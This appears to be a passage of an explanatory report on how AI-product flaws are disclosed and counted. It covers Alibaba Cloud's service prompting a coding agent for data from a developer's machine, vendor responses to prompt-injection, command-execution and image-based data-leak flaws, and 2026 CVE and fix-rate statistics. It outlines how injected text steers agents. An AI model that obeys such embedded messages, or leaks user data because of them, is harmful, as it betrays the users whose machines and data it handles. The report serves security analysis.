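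The developer sent nothing and checked where the message came from. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and the message appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying text. These checks suggest that the message came from the service itself, but they were run on one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the message. It said frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a measure against suspected abuse. It said it wanted the details only to tell suspicious automated traffic from normal use. It promised to use such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop delivering them as prompts. The Hacker News notes that a single request also produced the message, although the company blamed frequent requests. The company hasn't said whether any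 agent sent it data.

Providers have good reason to detect abuse, but Alibaba Cloud could have blocked the requests or asked the account's owner for an explanation. Instead, it asked the agent for information from the developer's computer without consulting the developer. A list of approved sites wouldn't have helped, because the message came from the service the developer had chosen to use.

It is also unclear whether to count this case as a security incident, because the server did what the company intended and nobody has shown that any data left a user's computer. A vulnerability database might therefore omit it, although the same message from an attacker would plainly be an attempted injection. If Alibaba Cloud keeps its promise, it will stop sending such messages, but agents will be as likely as before to obey similar messages from others.

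### Bug, limitation or intended behaviour

When a researcher reports a flaw in an AI product, the vendor must decide what kind of problem it is. If the vendor accepts it as a vulnerability, engineers fix it, and the vendor may pay a reward and publish a CVE. If the vendor sees it as a limitation of the model, the example may go to the people who train the next version. If the vendor considers the behaviour intended, or a risk the user has accepted, the only result may be a warning on a help page.

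Vendors issue many of the CVE records for their own products, so their decisions on vulnerability reports directly affect the public count. Vendors have often responded differently to similar reports.

Vendors have responded differently to flaws that let attackers run commands through coding agents. Check Point Research found that a setting hidden in a project's files could make Claude Code run a command as soon as it opened the project, before the developer had seen the file. The flaw received a CVE (CVE-2025-59536) and a patch. Google also patched a highest-severity flaw in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, but it treated code execution through injection in Antigravity as a known issue and offered no reward for reporting it.

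The causes of the flaws may explain the difference. Claude Code's ordinary software ran a command without asking the user, and a programmer can add a check for that. No single patch can prevent what happened in Antigravity, where the model followed hostile text. Sorting flaws by cause is a sensible way to organise repairs, but a user who loses a password suffers the same harm from either kind.

Vendors also disagreed about how to treat leaked system prompts. Alibaba and Baidu rewarded Yang and colleagues for their reports, whereas OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bug rewards because it can't fix them one at a time. The researchers could reply that the leaks surprised many developers.

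Vendors also responded differently to assistants that leak data through images. EchoLeak received a CVE because it exposed data, even though customers had nothing to install. Writer.com denied that a similar leak was a security issue but apparently fixed it later, so a count of acknowledged vulnerabilities would miss that fix.

A count of rewards would miss some flaws, such as the link-following gap in Claude that Anthropic said it had already found. Companies usually pay only for information they don't have, so the size of a reward programme doesn't reliably show how many flaws outsiders have demonstrated.

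Classification affects users as well as statistics, because a CVE lets an administrator look up which versions are unsafe, while a general warning about injection gives them nothing to install. But a CVE can also make a problem look narrower than it is. Check Point Research reported that Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot share the design behind the Claude Code flaws, in which an agent automatically trusts a project's files. Months after that report, a self-spreading program planted itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools.

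Some vendors have good reason to doubt that prompt injection should be tracked as a list of separate bugs. Writing for Google, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A vendor who believes this could still publish how many reports it received, how many it accepted, and why it declined the rest. Outsiders could then tell whether attacks had fallen or the vendor had changed what it counts.

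### Why disclosure counts rose in 2026

Disclosures of flaws in all software, most of it unrelated to AI products, rose sharply in 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey whose authors include staff of the US standards agency NIST, counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. These totals alone do not show that software became twice as dangerous in a year.

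The age of the flaws suggests that the surge in reports comes at least partly from people finding old bugs. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, reports of serious bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. This evidence is limited because they could date the code for most records about the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of the others.

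More people are also looking for flaws. The records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never been credited before. Vendors searched their own products harder too. The number of records they issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, after growing by no more than a factor of 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025.

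AI probably did much of this searching, but the records can't show how much. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That rise makes up only about 4% of the total increase, but most records name no tool, so the true share could be far larger. Developers may also have written more faulty code.

The same caution applies to flaws in AI tools, where the count depends heavily on how researchers search, as the differing totals for MCP showed. If twice as many people test AI agents next year and find twice as many flaws, the agents may be no worse. A lower count could mean that vendors had fixed the flaws or that researchers had moved on to something else.

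Lbath and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after a flaw was reported. In a sample from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to repair a flaw, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. This suggests that vendors have kept up so far. But the median includes only repaired flaws, so it wouldn't rise if more flaws were left unrepaired. The share of reports that lead to a repair is less encouraging.

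| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder (selected reports) | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet (bulk reports) | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| syzbot, an older automated tool (2019–2023, within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

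Some of the 2026 reports were recent and may still lead to fixes. The programmes also covered different software and flaws of different severity, so the way they sent their reports can't fully explain the gap. According to the syzbot figures, maintainers left most bulk reports unfixed even before AI began writing them.

Attacks haven't visibly sped up either. For flaws that the US agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was between two and five days in every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that these figures may be steady because defenders have absorbed more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down, or because attackers aren't yet using AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. The records don't show which explanation is right, and OWASP has much the same difficulty with prompt injection. Lbath and colleagues recommend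 that future records name the tool that found each flaw.
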